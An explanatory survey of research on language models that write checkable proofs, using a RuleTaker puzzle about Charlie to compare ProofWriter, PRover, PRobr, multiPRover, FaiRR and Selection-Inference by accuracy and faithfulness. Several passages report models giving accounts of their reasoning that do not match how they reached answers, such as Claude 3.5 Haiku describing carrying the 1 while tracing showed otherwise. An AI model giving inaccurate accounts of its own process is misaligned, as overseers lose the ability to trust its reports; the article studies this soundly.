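# Checkable proofs from language models: what they reveal about reasoning, how training on them affects generalisation, and what they cost

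## What a proof adds to a model's answer

When a language model gives only an answer, the reader has no reasoning to check. Developers can train the model to write a proof as well, a chain of small steps from the stated facts to the answer. A person can then check each step, or a program can if the model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Researchers began in 2020 with toy logic puzzles in English and later moved to school problems and research mathematics.

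Proofs take effort to produce and read. Whether they are worth it depends on whether a proof lets readers see how the model reached its answer or only whether the answer holds, whether training on proofs helps a model do better on longer or unfamiliar problems, and how much a set of worked proofs costs compared with a set of bare answers.

### Why Charlie is quiet

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) gives a model a short passage of facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. In one passage, the facts include that Charlie is blue and big. The rules include that blue people are kind, that kind people are young, and that anyone both big and young is quiet. The passage also contains irrelevant sentences, such as one saying that Dave is white. The question is whether Charlie is quiet.

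The bare answer is one word, "true", and a reader who doubts it has to solve the puzzle again. The proof looks like this:

```
Charlie is blue
      |  blue people are kind
      v
Charlie is kind
      |  kind people are young
      v
Charlie is young        Charlie is big
      |                       |
      +-----------+-----------+
                  |  big and young people are quiet
                  v
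          Charlie is quiet
```

Tafjord and colleagues define a proof as a graph of this sort, without loops, in which facts feed into rules and rules yield new facts. "Charlie is kind" and "Charlie is young" are intermediate conclusions that don't appear in the passage. Including them makes the proof easy to check (PRover, an earlier proof-writing system, left them out). For each arrow, the reader checks whether the rule is in the passage and whether something above the arrow meets each of the rule's conditions. Each step uses one rule and at most two facts. The longest chain, from blue to quiet, has three inferences, so the proof depth is three.

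### Correct, valid, faithful

An answer is correct if it is true. A proof is valid if every step follows from the premises or from earlier steps and the last step is the claim. It is faithful if its steps are the ones that produced the model's answer. A model's output can easily have one of these properties without the others.

Suppose the model writes, "Charlie is big, so he is young; he is big and young, so he is quiet." The answer is correct, and every statement about Charlie in the proof is true. But the proof is invalid, because no rule leads from big to young, and the same reasoning would make any big person quiet. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens with school arithmetic problems. Their "trace error rate" is the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong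 step, and the best earlier result they cite is 14%. They report it separately from wrong answers because a program can filter out wrong answers by comparing them with the answer key, but it can't filter out wrong steps that way.

Suppose instead that the model has learned to answer "true" whenever a passage contains many rules. It answers "true" for Charlie, then writes out the graph above. The proof is valid, but it played no part in the answer. A reader can't tell this from the text, because a model that had derived the answer could have written the same words. To find out, someone has to experiment on the model, for instance by deleting "Charlie is blue" and seeing whether the answer changes.

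In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect the model's actual reasoning process. Most later work uses this distinction, including *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges can't assess faithfulness by reading, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. A plausible explanation can also be invalid, since a reader might miss an unsupported step such as inferring "young" from "big". Oana-Maria Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, makes a point closer to the case of proofs when she warns against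 confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for the task.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, counting a reasoning process as faithful only if it is both correct and causally tied to the answer. By that definition, a model that really did infer "young" from "big", and wrote that it had, has given an unfaithful account. This seems unhelpful, because someone debugging the model would want an accurate record of the bad inference. As used here, "faithful" does not imply that the reasoning is valid.

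### The RuleTaker task

The rule-counting model is more plausible than it sounds. Charlie's passage follows the format of RuleTaker, a task that *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced to test whether a language model could apply rules written in English. A program generates up to 16 facts and nine rules, derives everything that follows from them, picks statements to ask about, and then uses templates to turn it all into English. The program therefore has the right answer to every question, and the proof where there is one. Statements that can't be proved from the passage, such as "Dave is quiet", count as false.

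The five main datasets hold 100,000 questions each and have maximum proof depths of 0 (the statement is already in the passage), 1, 2, 3 and 5. Two further collections test models on unfamiliar material. Birds-Electricity contains small hand-written rule sets about which birds can fly and when a light bulb glows. ParaRules has 40,000 questions on passages that crowdworkers reworded, so a plain statement that Bob is cold might become a description of Bob sitting in the snow. Tafjord and colleagues later regenerated the main datasets to fix some errors with negation, and added a version in which an unprovable statement counts as unknown instead of false. Their data list every possible proof of each provable answer, with more than 3,000 for some depth-5 questions. Exact proof accuracy counts a generated proof as correct only if it exactly matches a listed one.

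Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa to read a passage and return a single true-or-false score, without writing any reasoning. Its training data contained no proofs, but it got 99.2% of questions right at depths up to 5.

They left open whether to call this reasoning, but they did run the deletion experiment, removing the sentences of each passage one at a time for 5,904 provable statements. When they removed an irrelevant sentence, the model correctly kept its answer more than 99% of the time. Removing a sentence that every proof needs should always change the answer from "true" to "false", but it did so in only 81% of cases. In the other 19%, the model still answered "true". The answers therefore mostly depend on the derivation, but less closely than 99% accuracy alone would have suggested.

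Models may also track statistical regularities in the puzzles. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, on similar puzzles. It scored almost perfectly when the same method generated both the training and the test puzzles. When they tested it on puzzles from a second method, with the same kinds of facts and rules, accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 57.3%, not far above chance. They also set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every puzzle up to depth 10, which shows that it had enough capacity. They concluded that training had taught it statistical regularities instead of the reasoning procedure. One such regularity is the number of rules. In puzzles without negation, an extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules tend to have more true answers. Balancing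 the data for rule count removes that clue but leaves countless others.

Researchers still use RuleTaker to test models that answer without written reasoning; *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) reports 97.6% accuracy for one. For models that do write out their reasoning, *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) introduces a harder test, with puzzles of the same family built in Prolog, a logic programming language, at depths up to 22. The researchers made half the queries unprovable by altering one necessary fact, so a model can correctly answer "unprovable" but give the wrong reason.

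All eight models tested did nearly perfectly on shallow puzzles. At depth 22 the strongest, OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5.5, correctly called 84 queries unprovable, but its reasoning summaries named the missing fact for only 34 of them. For another 21, the summaries gave as missing facts that were actually provable. OpenAI keeps the full reasoning private, so the model may have had better grounds than the summaries show. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's correct answers are less likely to have had good grounds, because it called 97 of the 100 provable queries unprovable, along with 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. A test with only unprovable queries would have missed this failure and made the model look good at the task.

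### Certificate or explanation

How much a gap between proof and answer matters depends on how the reader will use the proof. One use is as a certificate, which supports the claim no matter how anyone arrived at it.

Programmers have relied on certificates for a long time. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, illustrate the idea with greatest common divisors. Take 252 and 198, whose greatest common divisor is 18. A certifying program returns 18 together with two extra numbers, 4 and −5, for which

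4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The user checks that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The program might have run Euclid's algorithm or made a lucky guess, but Alkassar and colleagues write that how it found the result "is of no concern to the user".

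The user still has to trust the checker, the person or program that decides whether the certificate is good. Checkers are usually far simpler than the programs they check. In a library of graph algorithms that Alkassar and colleagues examined, one algorithm and its implementation took 15 pages to describe, while its checker fitted on one page. But because of a bug, the checker accepted solutions without confirming that they used only connections in the graph.

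Charlie's graph works as a certificate too, even when it comes from the rule-counting model. Requiring certificates would also expose the rule-counting. The model will eventually meet a passage with many rules and an unprovable statement, and it will answer "true" but have no valid proof to write. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) calls this kind of assurance "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the user accepts a claim by checking its support, without access to the model's internals.

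A proof covers only one answer, and it shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that Charlie is really blue. Some answers are also harder to check than others. "Charlie is quiet" has a short proof, but when a statement is unprovable, ProofWriter gives only the word "None", and a reader who wants to confirm that no proof exists has to search the rules.

The other use of a proof is as an explanation of how the model got there. Somebody who wants to predict the model's behaviour on the next passage, or to find out whether it relies on something it shouldn't, needs an explanation, and a valid proof may not be one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a small real case. Researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out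 the last digit exactly. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. The schoolbook method does prove that the sum is 95, so it makes a fine certificate. As a description of what they had seen in the model, it was wrong. (Their method captures only part of the computation, so there may be more going on than those two pathways.)

Claude gave that account after the fact. Steps that a model writes before its answer are more likely to be the ones it used, though Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) doubt even that in *State over Tokens*. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard between resets. The board holds what the person needs for the next round but doesn't record the mental work within a round, and the words might be in a private code. Levy and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is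 not a faithful explanation of the computation.

That is right about the inside of each round, but it sets a very high bar for calling a proof faithful. If the model writes "Charlie is kind", and changing those words changes the answer, then the step helped produce the answer, whatever happened inside the model between "blue" and "kind". A proof can be faithful about its steps without showing how the model got from one to the next. Tafjord and colleagues call some of ProofWriter's proofs faithful in this sense.

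### What trainers can supply

Charlie's puzzle can provide several kinds of training signal. An answer label is only the word "true". RoBERTa learned RuleTaker from such labels alone, so its training was answer-only. A proof annotation is the full derivation, from "Charlie is blue" to "Charlie is quiet", which the model learns to imitate.

A step label records whether a step the model wrote is correct, so labelling needs an attempt from the model. In the flawed attempt from earlier, the model infers that Charlie is young from the fact that Charlie is big, and then infers from both that Charlie is quiet. An annotator marks the first step as incorrect. The second is less clear, because taken alone it applies a real rule properly. The annotators who worked for Uesato and colleagues marked only the first major mistake in a solution, and everything from that point on counted as incorrect, so both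 steps would fail. If each step were judged on its own premises, the second would pass.

Trainers can also give one verdict on a proof as a whole. Proof supervision covers all of these signals except the answer label.

Much of the literature sorts them into "outcome" and "process" supervision, but papers draw the boundary in different places. Uesato and colleagues count both imitating worked solutions and learning from step labels as process-based training. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines process supervision by step labels alone; under its outcome supervision, the learner may see every step of a solution but not which steps are right. A finding about "process supervision" may therefore depend on annotators writing derivations from scratch, or on annotators reading derivations and marking where they go wrong. RuleTaker's generator produces derivations automatically, but for most other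 problems a person or another model has to write or mark them.

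## Predicting an answer and its proof side by side

The RoBERTa model that Clark and colleagues trained on RuleTaker puzzles returned only a true-or-false score, without a proof to check. In *PROVER*, Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) added two outputs to that model so that it also predicts a proof graph. Their system, PRover, was the first to produce proofs for these puzzles. It gets nearly every answer right, but on the deepest puzzles it gets about a third of the proofs wrong.

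### One encoder, three outputs

PRover's graphs contain only sentences from the passage. "Charlie is kind" and "Charlie is young" therefore drop out of Charlie's proof, and arrows run directly from one rule to the next. That leaves two facts, three rules and four arrows:

```
Charlie is blue --> blue people are kind --> kind people are young --+

|

v
Charlie is big ------------------------> big and young people are quiet
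```

To produce this, RoBERTa first turns the passage and the question into vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word) and one for a marker at the start of the input. The marker's vector serves as a summary of the whole input. Three small classifiers, called heads, take these vectors as input.

The answer head, which is identical to the one in Clark and colleagues' model, takes the summary vector and outputs the probability of "true". The node head averages the token vectors of each fact or rule and outputs the probability that the sentence belongs in the proof. The edge head outputs the probability that each possible arrow between two sentences belongs in the proof. It uses the two sentences' vectors and the difference between them, which helps it distinguish the arrow's two possible directions.

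Some rules have negative conditions, such as "if someone is young and not kind then they are big". Since unprovable statements count as false in these puzzles, a proof can use "Dave is not kind" whenever "Dave is kind" can't be proved from the passage. PRover represents all such assumptions with a single extra node, so the graph doesn't show which ones the proof uses.

Saha and colleagues trained the three heads together by minimising the sum of their losses:

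```
L = L_QA + L_Node + L_Edge
```

Each term is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.5 gives about 0.7. All three terms update the shared RoBERTa encoder, so the proof annotations can affect the answer, but only by changing the vectors that reach the answer head.

Most possible arrows make no sense. A passage with 25 sentences, plus the extra node, has 650 ordered pairs. Saha and colleagues therefore excluded the impossible arrows from the loss during training by masking arrows from a sentence to itself, arrows that end at a fact, and arrows to or from sentences outside the proof. For Charlie, this leaves 12 candidates, four of which should be present.

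At test time, PRover fixes the set of nodes first and then chooses the arrows by integer linear programming, a method for finding the best set of yes-or-no choices under constraints. If the edge head gives an arrow probability φ, including it scores φ and leaving it out scores 1 − φ. Without constraints, the program would keep every arrow above 0.5. Suppose the edge head gave only 0.4 to the arrow from "kind people are young" to the final rule. Dropping that arrow would split Charlie's proof into two pieces. The program has to return a connected graph, so it keeps the arrow, which lowers the total score by 0.2, unless joining the pieces elsewhere would lower the score by less.

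It uses an imaginary flow of water to ensure that the nodes are connected. For Charlie's five nodes, five units enter at one node and each node drains one unit. All the water can drain only if the chosen arrows connect all five nodes, whichever way the arrows point.

This last constraint mattered little, because without it only 57 graphs in a test set of about 20,000 were disconnected. The masking mattered more, since removing all the constraints lowered exact proof accuracy from 87.1% to 81.9%, and applying them only at test time raised it to just 82.9%. Answer accuracy stayed between 99.2% and 99.5% in every variant, including one with no proof heads.

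Saha and colleagues call the resulting graphs valid, but the constraints cover only their form. Whether each step follows logically depends entirely on what the heads have learned. For example, the program would accept an arrow from "blue people are kind" to "big and young people are quiet", although being kind is not one of the second rule's conditions.

### Accuracy by depth

The table gives PRover's results, in percent, after training on puzzles of depth up to 5 and testing on new ones of the same kind.

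| Depth | Questions | Answer correct | Right facts and rules | Proof exactly correct | Answer and proof both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 100 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| 1 | 4,434 | 99.0 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.1 |
| 2 | 2,915 | 98.8 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| 3 | 2,396 | 99.1 | 82.3 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 2,134 | 98.8 | 77.7 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 2,003 | 99.3 | 76.0 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| All | 20,192 | 99.3 | 89.2 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

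PRover's answers are as accurate at depth 5 as at depth 1, but its proofs get steadily worse with depth. At depth 5, it picks the wrong facts and rules for 24% of questions, and for another 11% it picks the right ones but connects them wrongly.

Exact match is a harsh measure, since a proof with one wrong arrow scores the same as a meaningless graph. Saha and colleagues point out that PRover finds six of the seven arrows in an average depth-5 proof. That average includes the 65% of proofs that are perfect, so it doesn't show that most failures are near misses. If we take the rounded figures at face value, the imperfect proofs have, on average, only about four of their seven arrows.

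The measure also treats a missing fact and a superfluous one alike. Among the depth-5 questions where PRover chose the wrong set of sentences, 42% of the sets lacked something necessary and had nothing extra. Another 25% had everything necessary plus something extra. A reader could probably still use many of the sets in the second group, because an irrelevant fact doesn't break a derivation the way a missing rule does.

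In other respects exact match is lenient. It gives full credit for any one of the listed proofs, and it can't penalise wrong intermediate conclusions, because PRover doesn't write any. It also gives credit for "proofs" of unprovable statements, for which the reference graph records the shallowest failed attempt at a derivation. Reproducing that graph doesn't show that every other attempt fails too. The depths in the table include these unprovable questions, which get their depth from the deepest search that fails, as Tafjord and colleagues explain.

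### A right proof beside a right answer

The last two columns of the table are almost identical. When PRover gets the proof right, it nearly always gets the answer right too. Saha and colleagues take this as empirical confirmation that its answers and proofs are consistent.

The observation is correct, but almost any two outputs with these accuracies would look much the same. If 99.3% of all answers are right, nearly all the answers that accompany a correct proof will be right as well. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, both outputs would be right for 0.993 × 0.871 = 86.5% of questions, compared with the observed 87.1%.

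The small difference is evidence that PRover's wrong answers tend to come with wrong proofs. PRover got about 140 answers wrong. If answer errors and proof errors were unrelated, about 120 of these would have come with a correct proof, but the published figures imply that at most about 20 did. However, a shared encoder could cause this by itself, since a passage that it represents badly will make all three heads less accurate.

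At depth 5, PRover gives a wrong proof for 34.9% of questions but still answers 98% of those questions correctly. Some of these proofs are wrong only because they include harmless extra material. Even so, if the answers came from the proofs, one would expect the wrong proofs to lead to more wrong answers.

The answer does not depend on the written graph, because the answer head takes only the summary vector as input. Deleting the node and edge heads from the trained system would leave every answer unchanged. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that they could have built a model that predicts the answer from the proof, but they chose a shared encoder instead. Tafjord and colleagues objected that there were "no guarantees that the model 'believed' the proofs", meaning that the answer head's predictions might contradict the steps shown in the graph.

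With less training data, PRover's answers are barely more likely to be right when its proofs are right. In *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained it on 1,000 questions instead of about 70,000. The retrained model got 28.0% of proofs exactly right and 51.3% of answers right. It got both right for 15.0% of questions, close to the 14.4% expected if proof and answer errors were unrelated.

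Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, draw a similar conclusion about ProofWriter. Between depths 4 and 5, one version's proof accuracy fell by about 22% and its answer accuracy by only 1%, which suggested to them that answers and proofs depend on different reasoning paths. This is weaker evidence than PRover's architecture, because a true-or-false question has only two possible answers, while a long proof can go wrong in many places. A model might therefore work through the right steps internally and still produce a wrong proof graph.

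To test whether PRover's answer head works through the right steps internally, Saha and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on puzzles without negation. They checked whether the sentences whose removal changed the answer were exactly those that every proof needs. This was true for 78.1% of questions with PRover and 74.5% with the model trained only on answers. Removing a single sentence that every proof needs changed PRover's answer 87.2% of the time and the answer-only model's 86.9% of the time. Training on proofs seems to have made the answers only slightly more dependent on the necessary facts.

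Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, found some evidence of hidden proof-like steps in another model. They studied LLaMA, a general-purpose language model, as it answered ProofWriter questions with only "true" or "false". They used a simple classifier to predict which sentences the proof needs, and where each one belongs in it, from LLaMA's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. The classifier did clearly better with these weights than with those of an untrained model. But Hou and colleagues kept only puzzles with at most one inference, and PRover's proofs go wrong mostly on puzzles that need longer proofs.

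Zhang and colleagues' BERT model gives a reason for doubt, because it learned statistical regularities instead of the reasoning procedure. When they trained it on puzzles from both of their generation methods at once, it scored almost perfectly on new puzzles from both, but its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when they slightly changed one method. Neither group tested PRover, so we don't know what happens between its input and its summary vector. A correct graph from PRover doesn't settle this, because it is compatible with either account.

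### Putting the graph into the answer

Sun and colleagues saw the separate answer head as PRover's main weakness and built a system, PRobr, whose answer takes the proof graph as an input. It assigns a score to every combination of an answer and a graph. Write *a* for the answer, *v*ᵢ for whether sentence *i* is in the proof, and *e*ᵢⱼ for whether an arrow runs from *i* to *j*. The score is a product:

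```
score(a, v, e) = Φ(a)  ×  ∏ Φᵢ(vᵢ, a)  ×  ∏ Φᵢⱼ(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ, a)
```

Small neural networks compute the factors. The first factor scores each answer alone, using the summary vector. Each factor Φᵢ scores a sentence together with the answer, with one value for each combination of in or out of the proof and true or false. Each factor Φᵢⱼ scores a pair of sentences and the arrow between them together with the answer, with 16 values. A sentence's place in the proof can therefore raise or lower an answer's score, which is impossible in PRover.

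Dividing by the sum of all possible scores would turn them into one joint probability distribution. But 25 sentences give 25 node variables, 600 arrow variables and one answer, so the sum would have 2⁶²⁶ terms. Sun and colleagues use a standard shortcut, pseudolikelihood, which considers the probability of one variable at a time with all the others held fixed. For the answer, only two scores are then needed:

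```
                               score(a, v, e)
p(a | v, e)  =  ---------------------------------------------
                 score(true, v, e)  +  score(false, v, e)
```

A separate set of heads predicts the graph used in this formula, with each node and arrow predicted independently, much as in PRover. During training, the answer part of the loss uses these predicted graphs, including their mistakes. When Sun and colleagues used the annotated graphs instead, answer accuracy was less consistent across test sets.

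On puzzles like those in training, PRobr predicts both answers and proofs more accurately than PRover. It gets 99.9% of answers and 88.8% of proofs right overall. At depth 5, it gets 72.2% of proofs right, compared with PRover's 65.1%. Its answers are also more accurate than PRover's after training on little data, or on shallow puzzles as long as some of them need an inference.

On unfamiliar puzzles, PRobr can give more accurate answers than PRover but less accurate proofs. The largest and hardest part of Birds-Electricity has 4,224 questions about electrical circuits, with twelve rules to apply. PRobr got 95.6% of the answers right, compared with PRover's 84.8%, but 77.7% of the proofs, compared with 80.6%. The share of questions with a right answer and a wrong proof rose from about 4% with PRover to 18% with PRobr.

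The gap was even wider when Sun and colleagues trained PRobr on questions from only 10% of the training passages. On Birds-Electricity as a whole, it then got 99.9% of answers right but only 55.4% of proofs, so nearly half of its correct answers came with an incorrect proof. PRobr is still perfectly consistent by Saha and colleagues' test, because the share of questions with both the answer and the proof right was also 55.4%.

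Sun and colleagues suggest that proofs may take a different form in a new subject, so that learning to write them in one subject helps with answers in another but not with proofs. They leave the question for later work. Some of the wrong graphs might also contain enough of the correct proof to support the answer. They can't be valid alternative proofs, because each Birds-Electricity question has only one correct proof.

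Another possibility is that the answer depends little on the graph. The factor Φ(a) still depends on the summary vector, as PRover's answer head does. The sentence vectors behind the other factors come from an encoder that processes the whole passage and the question, so they can also carry information about the answer, regardless of the graph. The formula makes the graph an input to the answer but doesn't determine how much weight it gets. To measure that, researchers would have to substitute a different graph and check whether the answer changes.

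Sun and colleagues' results are only weak evidence that PRobr's answers and proofs are more closely linked than PRover's. After training on 1,000 questions, PRobr got the proof right for 21.1% of questions and both the proof and the answer right for 18.4%. PRover's figures were 28.0% and 15.0%, a much larger gap. Most of the narrowing comes from PRobr's better answers. It answered 82.1% of questions correctly, so it would have got both right for 17.3% even if its answer and proof errors were unrelated.

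### Several proofs of one answer

Even a system that derives its answer from a proof may have several proofs to choose from. Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021), in *MULTIPROVER*, found that 13% of the questions in the depth-5 dataset have more than one proof, as do 23% of those that need five inferences. PRover was trained on one proof per question and generates only one per question in testing. Its score drops from 87.1% to 81.2% if the test requires every correct proof as well as the right answer.

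multiPRover learns to produce the full set of proof graphs for a question. Taking PRover's three best graphs doesn't work, because most questions have only one proof and the additional graphs are nearly always wrong. One version of multiPRover predicts up to three graphs in parallel, while the other generates them one at a time, conditioning each on the earlier ones, and stops when it generates an empty graph. Since the proofs have no natural order, the training loss uses the pairing of predicted and reference graphs that gives the lowest total error. The sequential version gets both the answer and the full set of proofs right for 85.5% of questions.

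In one of the paper's examples, the statement to be proved is already in the passage. PRover gives that single fact as its proof, while multiPRover adds two longer derivations. Saha and colleagues argue that the longer ones make the system's reasoning more transparent. But the single fact is the best of the three for checking the answer, and having three proofs doesn't show which of them, if any, the system used to reach it, because multiPRover's answer still comes from a separate head, as in PRover.

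Suppose Charlie's passage also stated that he is young. There would then be two proofs that he is quiet, one that starts from "Charlie is blue" and a shorter one that skips it. A model trained on one of these proofs would learn to write that one, however it reached its answer. If deleting "Charlie is blue" changed the answer, that would show that the model had relied on the longer proof. If the model still answered "true", the test would be inconclusive, because the model might have used the shorter proof all along or switched to it after the deletion.

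## Building the answer from single proof steps

PRover predicts its answer separately from its proof graph. One version of ProofWriter, by Tafjord and colleagues, instead derives the answer from its proof steps. The model makes one inference at a time from the passage, and an ordinary program then checks whether the conclusions include the statement in question.

### Charlie's puzzle, one inference at a time

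This iterative version of ProofWriter is built on T5, a general-purpose model that turns one text into another. It takes a passage and a fixed request for a single-step inference, and outputs a new conclusion that needs only one rule, followed by the sentences that support it. A program adds the conclusion to the passage and runs the model again, until the model outputs "None".

Charlie's passage also states that Erin is young, and one of its rules makes anyone who is young and not kind big. A run on the sentences mentioned so far could go like this:

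| Run | New conclusion | Supporting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charlie is kind | Charlie is blue; blue people are kind |
| 2 | Erin is big | Erin is young; Erin is not kind (assumed, as nothing proves that she is); young people who are not kind are big |
| 3 | Charlie is young | Charlie is kind; kind people are young |
| 4 | Charlie is quiet | Charlie is big; Charlie is young; big and young people are quiet |
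| 5 | Erin is quiet | Erin is big; Erin is young; big and young people are quiet |
| 6 | None | |

The program finds "Charlie is quiet" in the list and answers "true". It builds the proof by working backwards from run 4 to run 3, then to run 1. If it had found "Charlie is not quiet", it would have answered "false". If it had found neither, it would have answered "false" or "unknown", depending on how the dataset treats unprovable statements.

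To train the model, Tafjord and colleagues split the derivations into single steps. A passage with three conclusions gives four training examples. In the last, the passage already includes all three conclusions and the target is "None". The conclusions are ordered randomly, except that each comes after any others it depends on.

They also trained an all-at-once version, which receives the question with the passage and writes the answer followed by the whole proof as one string. Since T5 writes from left to right, the written proof can't affect the answer, just as in PRover.

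### Proofs longer than those in training

Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on puzzles with questions up to depth 3 and tested them on questions up to depth 5. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly when unprovable statements count as false.

| Depth | Answers, all-at-once | Answers, iterative | Proofs, all-at-once | Proofs, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
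| 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

The all-at-once proofs are slightly better than the iterative model's at depth 3, but barely a quarter of them are correct at depth 5. The iterative model's accuracy drops by less than three points between those depths, since a deeper proof only requires it to do more tasks of a familiar kind.

An all-at-once model closes the gap when trained on questions up to depth 5, getting 89.3% of the depth-5 proofs right, so the iterative design mainly helps with proofs longer than those in training. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the limit of 3 applies only to the questions. Some passages in the depth-3 collection support conclusions up to seven steps deep, and the iterative model's training covered every conclusion of a passage. The depth labels seem sound, since *Certify What You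 Plant* (2026), an audit of logic datasets, confirmed them.

The drop in the all-at-once model's answer accuracy is less robust than the drop in its proof accuracy. When unprovable statements counted as unknown instead of false, it got 93.7% of depth-5 answers right but only 35.1% of proofs. On the data used in the table, a smaller T5 model was better than the large model at answering (92.3%) but worse at proving (12.4%), which would be odd if the answers came from the proofs.

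Tafjord and colleagues then tested whether the all-at-once model would confirm its own proofs. For each step, they gave the model only the sentences that the step used and asked whether the step's conclusion was true. In the Charlie example, this would mean giving the model "Charlie is kind" and "kind people are young" and asking whether Charlie is young.

At depth 3, the model confirmed nearly all of its correct proofs. At depth 5, it confirmed only about half of them. 27.4% of its proofs were correct, and 13.8% were both correct and confirmed. A proof scored as correct can still fail confirmation because the scoring ignores the wording of intermediate conclusions. For example, the model might cite the right facts and rules but write "Charlie is round" instead of "Charlie is young".

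Passing the test shows that the model's answers are consistent with the proof, but not that the model used the proof's steps to reach its original answer. Tafjord and colleagues argue that the iterative proofs don't need the test, because they consist of inferences the model actually made.

### Restricting the input to each step

Sanyal and colleagues object that iterative ProofWriter writes each conclusion before its proof. In run 1, the model writes "Charlie is kind" with the whole passage as input and only then cites two sentences. Later runs do build on the conclusions of earlier ones, but within a run the model may not have used the sentences it cites to reach its conclusion.

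At depth 5, the iterative model gets 98.9% of answers right but only 87.8% of proofs. So for about one question in nine, it derives the right conclusion but its citations don't match any listed proof.

Sanyal and colleagues also examined some of the model's mistakes. Given "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", the model correctly inferred that Chris is quiet. When they added "Steve is blue", it concluded that Dave is quiet and cited the same two sentences as before. The passage doesn't mention Dave, though the name is common in the training puzzles. Since the cited sentences hadn't changed, something else must have changed the conclusion. Sanyal and colleagues chose these passages because the model had failed on them, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

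Their own system, FaiRR, splits each inference among three separately trained models:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rule selector | The question, all facts and all rules | One rule, or a signal to stop |
| Fact selector | The question, the chosen rule and all facts | The facts to use with the rule |
| Composer | The chosen rule and facts | A new conclusion |

For Charlie, the rule selector might pick "blue people are kind" and the fact selector "Charlie is blue". The composer receives both sentences and writes "Charlie is kind". It can't skip ahead to "Charlie is quiet" because its input doesn't mention quietness. ProofWriter could still skip ahead even if it had to cite its sentences first, because a model with the whole passage as input could reach a conclusion internally and then choose citations to fit.

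The restrictions slightly reduce accuracy on puzzles of the depths seen in training, and reduce it more on deeper ones. After training up to depth 3, FaiRR gets 95.3% of proofs and 96.6% of answers right at depth 3, compared with 99.1% and 99.7% for iterative ProofWriter. At depth 5, FaiRR gets 68.1% of proofs and 79.2% of answers right, compared with 82.3% and 96.5% for an iterative ProofWriter of similar size. Of the 50 errors that Sanyal and colleagues inspected, 80% occurred because the rule selector stopped too early.

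FaiRR handles unfamiliar names better than ProofWriter. When Sanyal and colleagues replaced the people and animals in the puzzles with new ones, FaiRR got 85.7% of depth-3 proofs right, compared with 67.8% for ProofWriter. ProofWriter was slightly ahead when they replaced the adjectives instead.

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, applied a similar split to a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters, using five worked examples in the prompt instead of further training. One module selects sentences from the passage, and another draws a conclusion from them without access to the question. The selection module scores the sentences in the passage and takes the most likely one, so it can't introduce a fact that isn't there.

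Unlike ProofWriter, this system can also answer open questions. When asked what Emily is afraid of, it selects "Emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice", then infers that Emily is afraid of mice.

The system averaged 58.75% on ten logic tasks. The same model got 41.32% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which it writes its reasoning and answer in one pass, and 2.94% when it answered directly. A model 40 times larger got 44.03% with chain-of-thought prompting. The system always ran for a fixed number of steps and took the last conclusion as the answer, so it could not detect when it was finished or stuck.

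### Relevant steps and valid steps

If the model that writes conclusions can't see the question, it can't jump to the desired result, but it also has less to guide it towards useful conclusions. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between valid steps and relevant ones. The trade-off matters more in ordinary English than in RuleTaker puzzles, because a few science facts support far more possible conclusions than a few templated rules.

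In one example, the statement to prove is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The premises are that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days. An earlier all-at-once system concluded that the next new moon will come 28 days after June 2. June doesn't appear in the premises, so the system had evidently taken the month from the statement it was supposed to prove.

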